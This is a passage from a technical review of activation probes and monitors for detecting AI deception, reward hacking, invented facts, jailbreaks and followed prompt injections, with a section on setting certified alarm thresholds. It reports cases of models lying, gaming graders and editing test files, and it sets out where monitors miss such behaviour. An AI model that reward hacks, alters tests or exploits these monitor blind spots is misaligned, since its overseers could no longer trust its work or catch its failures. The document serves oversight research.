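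The stress test also shows that training on on-policy text is neither necessary nor sufficient for a probe to transfer. The best probe was trained entirely on inserted answers and still worked well on answers that the models had written. The "Did you lie?" probe was trained on the model's own lies but failed when both answers followed the same character prompt. Off-policy text is most likely to harm transfer when the inserted examples differ from real ones in a way that also predicts the label. If a developer has to use off-policy text, the examples for each label should include both answers the target model is likely to give and answers it is unlikely to give, and the final test should use answers that the model wrote.

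### Separating what a model knows from the role it plays

Al Zami and colleagues proposed measuring two parts of a lie separately, without training on any labelled lies. To compute a persona direction, they had a model play 12 deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and 13 honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then subtracted the average activation of the honest roles from that of the deceptive ones.

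To find a knowledge direction, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. They inserted the same denial of knowledge after every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. Because the replies were identical, their wording could not account for the difference between the two groups.

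On Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral and Gemma, the persona direction generalised better than probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for the probes. On Qwen it did worse, scoring 0.453 against the probes' 0.559. On Llama's identically worded denials it scored 0.721, no better than the best random directions, so for lies about knowledge it had mainly detected the wording of denials.

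The knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the same denials. On Mistral it scored 0.840, while random directions reached 0.755. It barely exceeded the random range on Qwen and did not exceed it on Gemma, although the Gemma test contained only 34 lies. An ordinary instruction-pair probe at the same layer did about as well on Llama, so there is little evidence that the knowledge direction works better. The answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time.

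Adding the two directions together gave an average score of 0.906 over five datasets on Llama, which is not significantly different from the 0.899 of the persona direction alone. At a threshold that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the combination caught 38% of lies and the persona direction caught 47%. The combination would have placed 16th of 30 in an outside competition on lie detection. The proposal is more useful for finding out what a probe is detecting than as a finished detector.

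### Testing a probe on a new behaviour

These results suggest a procedure for developers who want to know whether a probe will work beyond its training data.

1. Write down what counts as a positive case, including whether a falsehood told in character counts. Check a sample of labels by hand, and for lies, check that the model gives the true answer when it has no reason to lie.
2. Hold out whole behaviours and whole data sources. A random split leaves the same templates and topics on both sides. On Llama, the single-dataset probes of Al Zami and colleagues averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others.
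3. Choose the layer, prompt and pooling rule without looking at the held-out groups. Trying several settings and reporting the best turns a test result into a ceiling.
4. Include hard negatives, which for deception are honest answers that resemble lies. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original instruction-pair probe flagged harmless fiction, and also a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company. Where possible, put honest and deceptive answers after the same prompt, or compare answers with identical wording.
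5. Train a simple classifier on word counts from the same examples and test it on the same held-out groups. If it matches the probe, the test gives no evidence that the probe detects more than wording. Random directions are a useful second comparison, since they show how high a score can be by luck.
6. Report every group's score, and give the worst beside the average. A long-input group belongs here too if live traffic will contain long inputs.

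The last step can change which detector looks best. The table shows Al Zami and colleagues' results for Llama on five Liars' Bench datasets, excluding the gender secret dataset.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Worst AUROC | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs, layer 20 | 0.682 | 0.12 | Denied knowledge |
| Instruction pairs, layer 40 | 0.778 | 0.338 | Insider trading |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 0.641 | Convincing game |
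| Persona direction | 0.899 | 0.712 | Harm-pressure choice |
| Persona and knowledge together | 0.906 | 0.820 | Harm-pressure choice |

Moving the instruction-pair probe to a deeper layer raises its average score but makes it fail on the insider trading dataset, where it had scored 0.93. Reversing the probe's sign would fix its score on that dataset but ruin its scores on others. The last two detectors have nearly equal averages, but their worst scores differ by more than 0.1, which would matter to an operator who does not know which kind of lie to expect. Worst scores are also less certain than averages, because they often come from small groups of examples. The harm-pressure choice dataset has only 134 lies for Llama, and a check by Cooney and colleagues suggests that perhaps a third of these are mislabelled.

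## Reading the signal while the model generates

A probe that judges finished answers well may still be of little use during generation. At that point it can use only the part of the answer generated so far, and its warning helps only if it comes before harmful text reaches the user or a harmful action takes effect. Scores based on a few tokens are also noisy, and scoring the same answer repeatedly creates more chances for a false alarm.

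A probe also can't score a token, such as an invented date, until the model has picked it. The model picks each token using the activations of the tokens before it, and computes the new token's own activations only on the next forward pass. Software can still withhold the token from the user until the score is ready, as it did in Alfano and colleagues' system.

Researchers who say that a probe detects something "early" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the activations show the behaviour before the text does, which they can test by giving a text monitor the same unfinished output. The second is that the probe predicts what the model will do, which requires comparing its predictions with those made from the prompt alone. The third is that the warning leaves time to act, which requires measuring the time between the alarm and the harm.

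### Updating a score with two running sums

Attention pooling seems badly suited to live use. Each token's share of the average depends on the weights of all the others, so every new token changes every share. But a token's own weight, exp(q·yⱼ), and its own score, v·yⱼ, stay the same when later tokens arrive. Kramár and colleagues use this to avoid recomputing the average. For each head, it is enough to keep two running sums:

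N = sum of (weight × token score), Z = sum of weights

pooled score = N / Z

Here is an example with made-up weights and scores for three tokens.

| Token | Weight | Token score | N | Z | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |

The software can discard each activation after adding it to the sums, so memory use stays constant however long the answer gets. Because the weights are exponentials and can become too large for the computer to store, Kramár and colleagues keep the logarithm of Z and update the pooled score directly:

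new score = old score + (weight / Z) × (token score − old score)

Z already includes the new token here. For the third token, this gives 0 + 5/8 × (4 − 0) = 2.5, as before.

As Z grows, each new token tends to move the pooled score less. The same dilution makes attention pooling miss short attacks in long prompts. A rolling window avoids this, and the software needs to store only the current window and the highest score so far. But the highest score never falls, so a single high-scoring window flags the whole answer.

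### Reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs of this in three small models: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned one version of each model on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of reward-hacking responses, and a control version on ordinary instructions. They trained four more versions on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples.

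The monitor reads the last four layers. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder turns the activation into about 8,000 features, a further step compresses them, and a logistic regression gives the probability that the activation came from the reward-hacking version rather than the control. The monitor averages these probabilities over all tokens and layers and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5. Its training data included no activations from the mixed versions.

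To test the monitor, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each finished answer was a hack. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags. The models answered without written reasoning.

| Reward-hacking share of training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
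| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks were. If 80% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the signal in Llama was strongest near the beginning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late in the reasoning when 5% or 10% of the training data consisted of reward-hacking examples, and was more even when the share was higher. These patterns held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens.

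Written reasoning also raised the average score of some versions trained on 5% or 10% reward-hacking data, mostly those of Llama and Falcon. It made little difference at 50% and 90%, where scores were already high, and the control versions' scores stayed low. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that more reasoning can amplify an existing tendency to hack, though they describe the evidence as correlational. The monitor scored the reasoning in one condition and the answer in the other, so some of the increase may come from comparing two kinds of text.

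The study did not test whether the probe detects hacking before a text monitor could. GPT-4o judged only finished answers, and the study used its verdicts as the correct labels rather than as a competing method. The probe-based monitor also reached its decision only at the end, because it used an average over the whole reasoning or answer.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE* that the training labels identify which version of the model wrote a response, not whether the response is a hack. Fine-tuning may leave traces in the activations from the first token, whatever the model goes on to write. An early signal may therefore reveal how the model was trained, which is useful for checking an update but not for deciding whether to stop a particular answer.

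Jiang and colleagues labelled 173,561 attempts at programming problems by a single model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4 labelled most of them individually from the final files and test results, and a rule labelled the rest as honest. Trying to cheat counted as dishonest even if it failed. The researchers compared honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem, so a monitor could not score well only by identifying problems where cheating was common. Their best monitor had an average AUROC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds.

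That monitor needs the finished files because it combines activations with simple features of the code. A version that uses only activations can score an unfinished turn. Much of the dishonesty in this task can also be detected from the text. Where the model could edit the tests, it did so in 98.2% of dishonest attempts, and comparing the test file before and after would reveal the change. The prompts also permitted shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

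Many tests of monitoring probes run the model on text that researchers supply. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), probes flagged nearly all supplied hacking responses with few false alarms, even after training that used the probes' scores to discourage hacking. According to the study, this result shows how well the probes recognize hacking in supplied text, not whether they would detect it in what the trained models write themselves.

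### Giving a text monitor the same unfinished reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe that reads activations with a model that reads the written reasoning, a comparison missing from the work on reward hacking. They tested a harmless property, which of four options a model would choose. They cut off the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at successive points. An attention probe predicted the final choice from the activations so far, while Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same partial reasoning and either named an answer or replied "N/A".

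On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start and Gemini caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two methods' rates of improvement during the reasoning was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. A probe can reveal a decision early only if the model has already made one, and on hard questions the model apparently has to do much of the reasoning first.

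The comparison favours the probe on easy questions. The researchers asked Gemini whether the reasoning had settled on an answer, and they allowed "N/A" so that Gemini would not solve the question itself. A text monitor told to guess the model's choice could probably have done well on many recall questions before reading any reasoning. The experiment shows that the model had not yet stated its answer, but it does not rule out that a text monitor could have predicted it.

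The probe needed its rule for pooling information across tokens. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, perhaps because no single token reliably encodes the answer in a long stretch of reasoning.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether one can predict if an open reasoning model's final answer to a harmful request will be a refusal. The written reasoning could be misleading, since a model might write that a request was illegal and then fulfil it. On one benchmark, a linear probe had an F1 of 69.1 (out of 100) with the full reasoning of s1.1-7B, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano and 43.6 for a smaller text classifier trained on the task.

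The probe's advantage was less consistent on other models. On two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe again had the best F1 score, but text classifiers did better on a measure that covers all thresholds (61.1 against 54.2 on one model and 53.2 against 52.7 on the other).

As Chan and colleagues gave the probe more of the reasoning, its F1 rose from about 50 with none to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Random guessing would score 27, so the probe could predict fairly well from the request alone. The researchers estimate that a reliable prediction needs about half of the reasoning. They compared the probe with text monitors only on complete reasoning, so the experiment shows that the probe can predict early, but not that it predicts better than text monitors at that stage.

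### Invented names, dates and citations

A long answer can mix correct facts with invented ones, so a single score for the whole answer is not very helpful. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token for whether it belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail.

The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each detail in models' answers to questions that call for many specific facts. On passages with planted errors, this procedure found 80.6% of the errors but also marked 15.8% of unchanged details as wrong.

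An annotated detail is often longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. Training therefore began by scoring every token and gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each detail. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. The LoRA probe adds trained weights to the model.

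| Method | AUROC, general facts | Invented details caught at 10% false alarms | AUROC, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of next-token probabilities | 0.712 | 30% | 0.647 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 39% | 0.604 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 65% | 0.873 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 72% | 0.906 |

Asking the models whether a sentence they had written contained something made up did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. But a probe on one model could judge answers written by another, and its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. Most of the signal is therefore available to a different model that reads the text. The main advantage of probing the generating model is that no second model has to run.

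The LoRA probe's extra weights also change what the model writes. Without a penalty for such changes, the altered Llama-3.1-8B won only 35.9% of comparisons with the original. Penalizing differences between the two models' next-token probabilities raised this to 52.8%, while AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. On short factual questions, the share that Llama-3.3-70B attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

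Their AUROCs also apply only if the monitor knows where each name or date begins and ends. *Features as Rewards* (2026) addresses this with two probes. One predicts whether a token belongs to the same detail as the token before it, and the other evaluates the resulting detail. This is closer to what a live system needs, although the second probe can't evaluate a detail until it is complete.

An earlier warning may be possible. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites a finding by Snel and Oh that the spread of next-token probabilities can be used to detect the first token of an invented passage with an AUROC near 0.8, but later tokens only at about chance level. One likely reason is that many surnames are plausible before the model starts to write one, but few continuations are plausible after that. A monitor that relies on uncertainty therefore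 has to catch the first token, whereas a trained probe can use the whole name.

### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Reasoning models often reach an answer, recheck it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the models' written reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each part ended with an intermediate answer. They trained small probes on the activation at the end of each part to predict whether that part's answer was correct.

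For a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.84 on competition problems from the MATH dataset and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on simpler school mathematics scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the puzzles.

The researchers also tested the probe before the model had written the intermediate answer. Accuracy on MATH was 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% halfway, 74% near the end and 79% at the answer. About 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best. Because the probe's training gave extra weight to incorrect answers, which were rarer, AUROC is a fairer measure of what it learned.

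Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model once an answer seemed likely enough to be right. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. Always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to five percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

Later work tests whether such probes track the progress of an attempt or just recognise hard questions. In *DRIFT* (2026), a detector for wrong answers scored only 4.9 AUROC points higher when given the whole answer than when given the first 5%. Most of its ability to predict errors was therefore available near the start of the answer.

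A simple example shows how far difficulty alone can go. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. A score that depends only on the problem cannot distinguish attempts at the same problem. Yet of the 100 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, it ranks 81 correctly, ties 18 and gets one wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

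overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, which is 0.18 in the example. If a test includes only one attempt per problem, λ is 0, and even a perfect score cannot show that the probe learned anything about the attempt itself.

Bulut predicted the success of each of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 answers from the model's success rate in its other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the answer's text or activations. A close reconstruction of a published probe that reads the first four tokens scored 0.849 overall, but only 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem, which is no better than chance.

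Bulut also tested early signals from two small models on new problems. Adding them to a prediction based on the question raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167. The test was too small to rule out a useful effect, and Bulut does not claim that activations never carry information about a particular attempt.

There is some evidence that activations during generation can help predict whether an answer will succeed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. When comparing answers to different questions, features of the questions predicted success about as well as activations did. But activations still helped distinguish successful from unsuccessful answers to the same question, even when the study included only questions for which no answer had yet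 stated a conclusion.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 from the first reasoning step alone, 0.197 higher than that of a simple word-based classifier using the same step. However, the result is based on only 89 cases. Activations at the first step also contain information about the question, so comparing attempts at the same problem would be more convincing.

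The same doubt applies to part of Zhang and colleagues' token savings. A rule based only on each problem's difficulty could also stop early on the easy ones and let the model continue on the rest. This matters to an operator who wants to catch an attempt as it goes wrong, but hardly to one who wants to save tokens.

### How much time a warning leaves

A monitor's lead time depends on what counts as harm. An invented fact usually does harm when the user reads it. In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a monitor raised its alarm within 1.2 tokens, on average, of the start of a factual error, and stopping there avoided 18.4 further tokens. That is early enough to cut off the rest of the answer, but the software would also have to delay its output by a few tokens to keep the user from seeing the error itself.

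Reasoning that the user does not see leaves more time to act on a probe's prediction before the answer begins. If Chan and colleagues' probe needs about half of a 4,000-token reasoning process, about 2,000 tokens remain. Waiting longer can improve the prediction but leaves less time to act on it. Probes trained to predict 50 sentences ahead had an F1 of 35 to 40 after at most five sentences and about 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences.

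The software running an agent can often delay an action until a check finishes. A test file altered by a coding agent has no effect until it runs, so Jiang and colleagues' 8-millisecond check would be in time even though it needs the finished files. But if the agent has already sent an email or deleted data, even a highly accurate score at the end of the turn is too late.

An operator may also need to know where the reasoning went wrong, for example to restart it from an earlier step. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could locate the error in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In failed attempts by the larger model, a probe at the midpoint missed 81% of the cases in which a single step had made the attempt unrecoverable. No single probe located that step more accurately than a rule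 based only on the length of the reasoning.

Average lead times can hide such misses when they include only the alarms a monitor raised. A monitor that catches two of ten harmful answers 100 tokens early and misses the other eight would still have an average lead time of 100 tokens.

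## Setting an alarm threshold under a false-alarm budget

The operator of a probe has to decide how high its score must be to raise an alarm. That decision usually starts from a false-alarm budget, the largest share of harmless tasks the operator is willing to interrupt or send for review. The rarer the harmful cases, the smaller this budget has to be. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for rogue agents, a language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the others. Only about 60% of its alarms were real, even though rogue cases were fairly common in the test, at 8.1%. A cascade allows a looser budget, but its first monitor still needs a threshold.

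### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over every threshold, including those that flag half of all harmless cases. Suppose the highest-scoring 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92% score below every harmful case. A random harmful case then outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case also flags at least 8% of harmless ones, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm budget catches no harmful cases.

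A second monitor might score half of the harmful cases above every harmless one and score the other half the same way as harmless cases. Its AUROC would be only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but it could catch half of the harmful cases with no false alarms.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case much like the first monitor. The paper evaluates detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of attacks that add a specially chosen string of characters to the request. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 11.4% of these attacks. At a threshold that flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, it would have caught all of them.

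Linear probes in the same study had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95 on four target models, but with a 1% false-alarm budget they caught only 19% to 42% of attacks.

A developer who chooses between monitors by AUROC may therefore choose the wrong one. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses that get stuck repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. A rule that flags any response at the limit has an almost perfect AUROC, but it can never give a warning in time. The researchers also trained probes on the open model Apertus-8B and set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses would raise an alarm. AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but in the 256 tokens before the repetition began, the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many tokens as the probe at the worst layer.

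Text monitors can also improve in overall accuracy while catching less at a low false-alarm rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting classifiers reason before answering improved their overall accuracy. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor may score a task many times, for example at every action or on every new attempt, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt it. The formula for tokens in a long text applies here too: with n independent scores and a false-alarm probability of p for each, the rate per task is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of 5% per score grows quickly:

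| Scores per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with at least one alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Scores within a task are rarely independent, since they come from much the same text. Without independence, the false-alarm rate per task can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. With ten scores at 5% each, it is 5% if the same tasks cause the false alarms at every score, and 50% if no task causes more than one. As Gao points out, the error rate per score therefore doesn't determine the error rate per task, no matter how many scores are collected.

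An operator could divide the false-alarm budget equally among the scores. With a 5% budget and ten scores, each score is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which keeps the total at or below 5% however the scores are related. But if the scores tend to rise and fall together, these thresholds are stricter than necessary and miss harmful cases that looser thresholds would catch within the same budget.

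It is better to record the highest score that each harmless task reaches and set the threshold using those maxima. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent rule for safe outputs, counting an alarm at any step as one false alarm for the whole sequence. Alfano and colleagues likewise count false alarms per conversation, and set their thresholds aiming to flag 5% of 3,846 harmless validation conversations. Their recurrent probe scored every token, and half of the conversations in the dataset were longer than about 19,000 tokens, yet it flagged 5.44% of harmless test conversations, close enough to 5% that chance could easily explain the difference.

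The validation and test conversations came from the same mix of sources. If live tasks are much longer than those used to set the threshold, the false-alarm rate per task may rise again.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Choosing a threshold that flags 5% of a sample of harmless cases does not reliably meet a 5% budget, even if the probe was not trained on those cases. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method on 1,000 datasets, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-alarm rate within the budget. This is because a random sample is about as likely to understate a threshold's false-alarm rate as to overstate it.

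To certify a threshold, the operator chooses a budget α and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The most cautious threshold that a sample can supply is the highest score among its m harmless cases. Let c be the score that a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold breaks the budget only if it lies below c, which happens only if all m cases scored below c. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the risk is (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this risk at or below δ requires:

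m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 cases. With 58, the risk is still 5.1%, and with 59 it falls to 4.8%. Smaller budgets need many more cases for the same 95% confidence:

| False-alarm budget | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of harmless cases | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains why 59 cases is the minimum. If a threshold at the highest score in the sample cannot guarantee the budget, no lower threshold can. Even with 59 cases, most harmful cases may also score below that threshold, and the monitor would miss them.

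A larger sample permits a lower threshold. If a threshold flags k of the m cases, the risk that its true rate exceeds α is at most the probability of getting k or fewer alarms when each case has probability α of causing one:

risk ≤ Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. With 100 cases and a 5% budget, the risk is at most 3.7% for a threshold that flags one case, 12% for one that flags two, and 62% for one that flags five, so the operator can allow only one flagged case.

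These calculations assume that the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. This matters when a language model gives whole-number scores, because many cases may have the same score, and lowering the threshold by one point can then add many alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, which keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over all the samples an operator might have drawn. It requires (k + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α, so 19 cases with no alarms are enough for a 5% budget. But an operator has only one sample, and the threshold set from it may have a false-alarm rate above the budget. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a 10% budget for a monitor of agents' text in *PrefixGuard*, and point out that it too holds only on average. *ConformalGuard* (2026) still found an advantage for conformal calibration, the family of methods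 that includes this one. With a 1% target, conformal calibration kept false alarms within the target on data like the calibration data, while other methods missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

Both guarantees require separate cases, and repeated rows (scored moments or attempts) from one task do not count separately. Suppose an operator has six harmless tasks with ten attempts each. If all attempts at a task get nearly the same score, the 60 rows provide only six independent pieces of evidence, far fewer than the required 59. The probability that all six tasks score below c is 0.95⁶, or 74%, so a threshold set at the highest score would probably exceed the false-alarm budget. Each task should therefore contribute one number, its highest score.

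### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao tested whether certified thresholds work in practice, using 95% confidence and budgets of 5% and 10%. Each setting has a different target:

- **High-stakes prompts:** whether a prompt from the data of McKenzie and colleagues describes a high-stakes situation. Each prompt is one case.
- **Refusals:** whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything. Each request is one case.
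- **Planted instructions:** whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out a prompt injection in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks. Each combination of a task and an injection is one case, which the agent attempts ten times.
- **Browser tasks:** whether an agent will fail a task in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. Each task template is one case.

Gao compared a text-only monitor, an activation-only probe, and a joint monitor that uses both text and activations. The table shows the share of positive cases each caught, with the actual false-alarm rate on test cases in brackets.

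| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts, text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes prompts, activations | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| High-stakes prompts, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| Refusals, activations | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
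| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| Planted instructions, text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| Planted instructions, last-token activation | 0.803 | 5.3% (0.0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| Planted instructions, joint | 0.799 | 2.6% (0.0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| Planted instructions, average activation | 0.922 | 0.0% (0.0%) | 10.5% (0.0%) |
| Browser tasks, text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
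| Browser tasks, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| Browser tasks, joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations improved detection in the first two settings. For high-stakes prompts, adding them to the text monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points at the 5% false-alarm budget (95% interval: 15 to 43). At the 10% budget, the gain was 8 points and the interval included zero. This text monitor used only features of the wording, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

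The comparison for refusals is more convincing because the text monitor also had three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Adding activations still raised detection by 11 points at the 5% budget and 4 points at the 10% budget, and both intervals were above zero. About a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, but most of the gain remained when Gao excluded those requests. But no monitor in the audit reached Gao's minimum of 80% detection at both budgets.

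The results for planted instructions depend on how Gao counts cases. The ten attempts at a case differ only in their randomly sampled tokens, and the agent may follow the planted instruction in some and ignore it in others. Gao counts a false alarm if the highest score among the safe attempts passes the threshold, and a detection if the highest score among the unsafe attempts does. A case with both kinds of attempt counts towards both rates. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had a safe attempt, 38 had an unsafe one, and 31 had both.

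At the 5% budget, no monitor caught more than two of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The probe that averages activations over the whole request had the highest AUROC but caught none. This slightly exaggerates the gap between its AUROC and its detection rate, because the AUROC is computed over individual attempts and the detection rate over cases. With only 38 cases, its true detection rate could also be as high as 9%. At the 10% budget, this probe caught four cases. The other three monitors, whose AUROCs were near 0.80, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%, about twice what Gao had intended.

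This test represents a system that may try a task ten times, so its rates do not apply to an agent that runs once. It also does not model a system that stops after the first alarm. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case, the joint monitor caught 64.3% of unsafe attempts at the 10% budget, with 11.8% false alarms. But only 14 cases had an unsafe first attempt, and when Gao repeated the test with each of the other attempts, detection ranged from 0% to 96%.

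The test includes only 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, two fewer than Gao's minimum of 40, and covers only one attack and one layer of one model. The four settings are not a random sample of uses, so the audit cannot show how often activation monitors fail in general.

### Telling three failures apart

An alarm threshold cannot be certified with too few independent harmless cases, and an operator can check for this before testing by counting them. For the browser tasks, Gao had 23 harmless templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget or the 59 needed for 5%. The test runs contained 2,237 scored moments, but more moments from the same templates would not have helped. Without a certified threshold, the monitor never raises an alarm, so reporting its false-alarm rate as 0% would be misleading. The operator can solve the problem only by collecting more independent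 cases, allowing a larger budget or accepting lower confidence.

**Overlapping scores.** When harmful and harmless cases get similar scores, a threshold that keeps false alarms on new cases within the budget can miss many harmful cases. In Gao's refusal setting, the activation probe detected 71.9% of harmful cases at the 5% budget, using a threshold certified on 372 calibration cases. An ordinary threshold without certification would have detected 74.8%, so caution about a small sample does not explain most of the misses. More calibration cases would not separate the overlapping scores, so the developer has to change the monitor.

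A probe can be trained to rank well only where the false-alarm rate is low. When Gao tried this for rates up to 10%, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell. This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A version for the 5% budget reduced detection to 57.4%.

Adding examples of the missed attacks can also help, but it may make the monitor miss other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious prompts with examples resembling the character-string attacks, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of these attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4% for the character-string attacks and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the other families.

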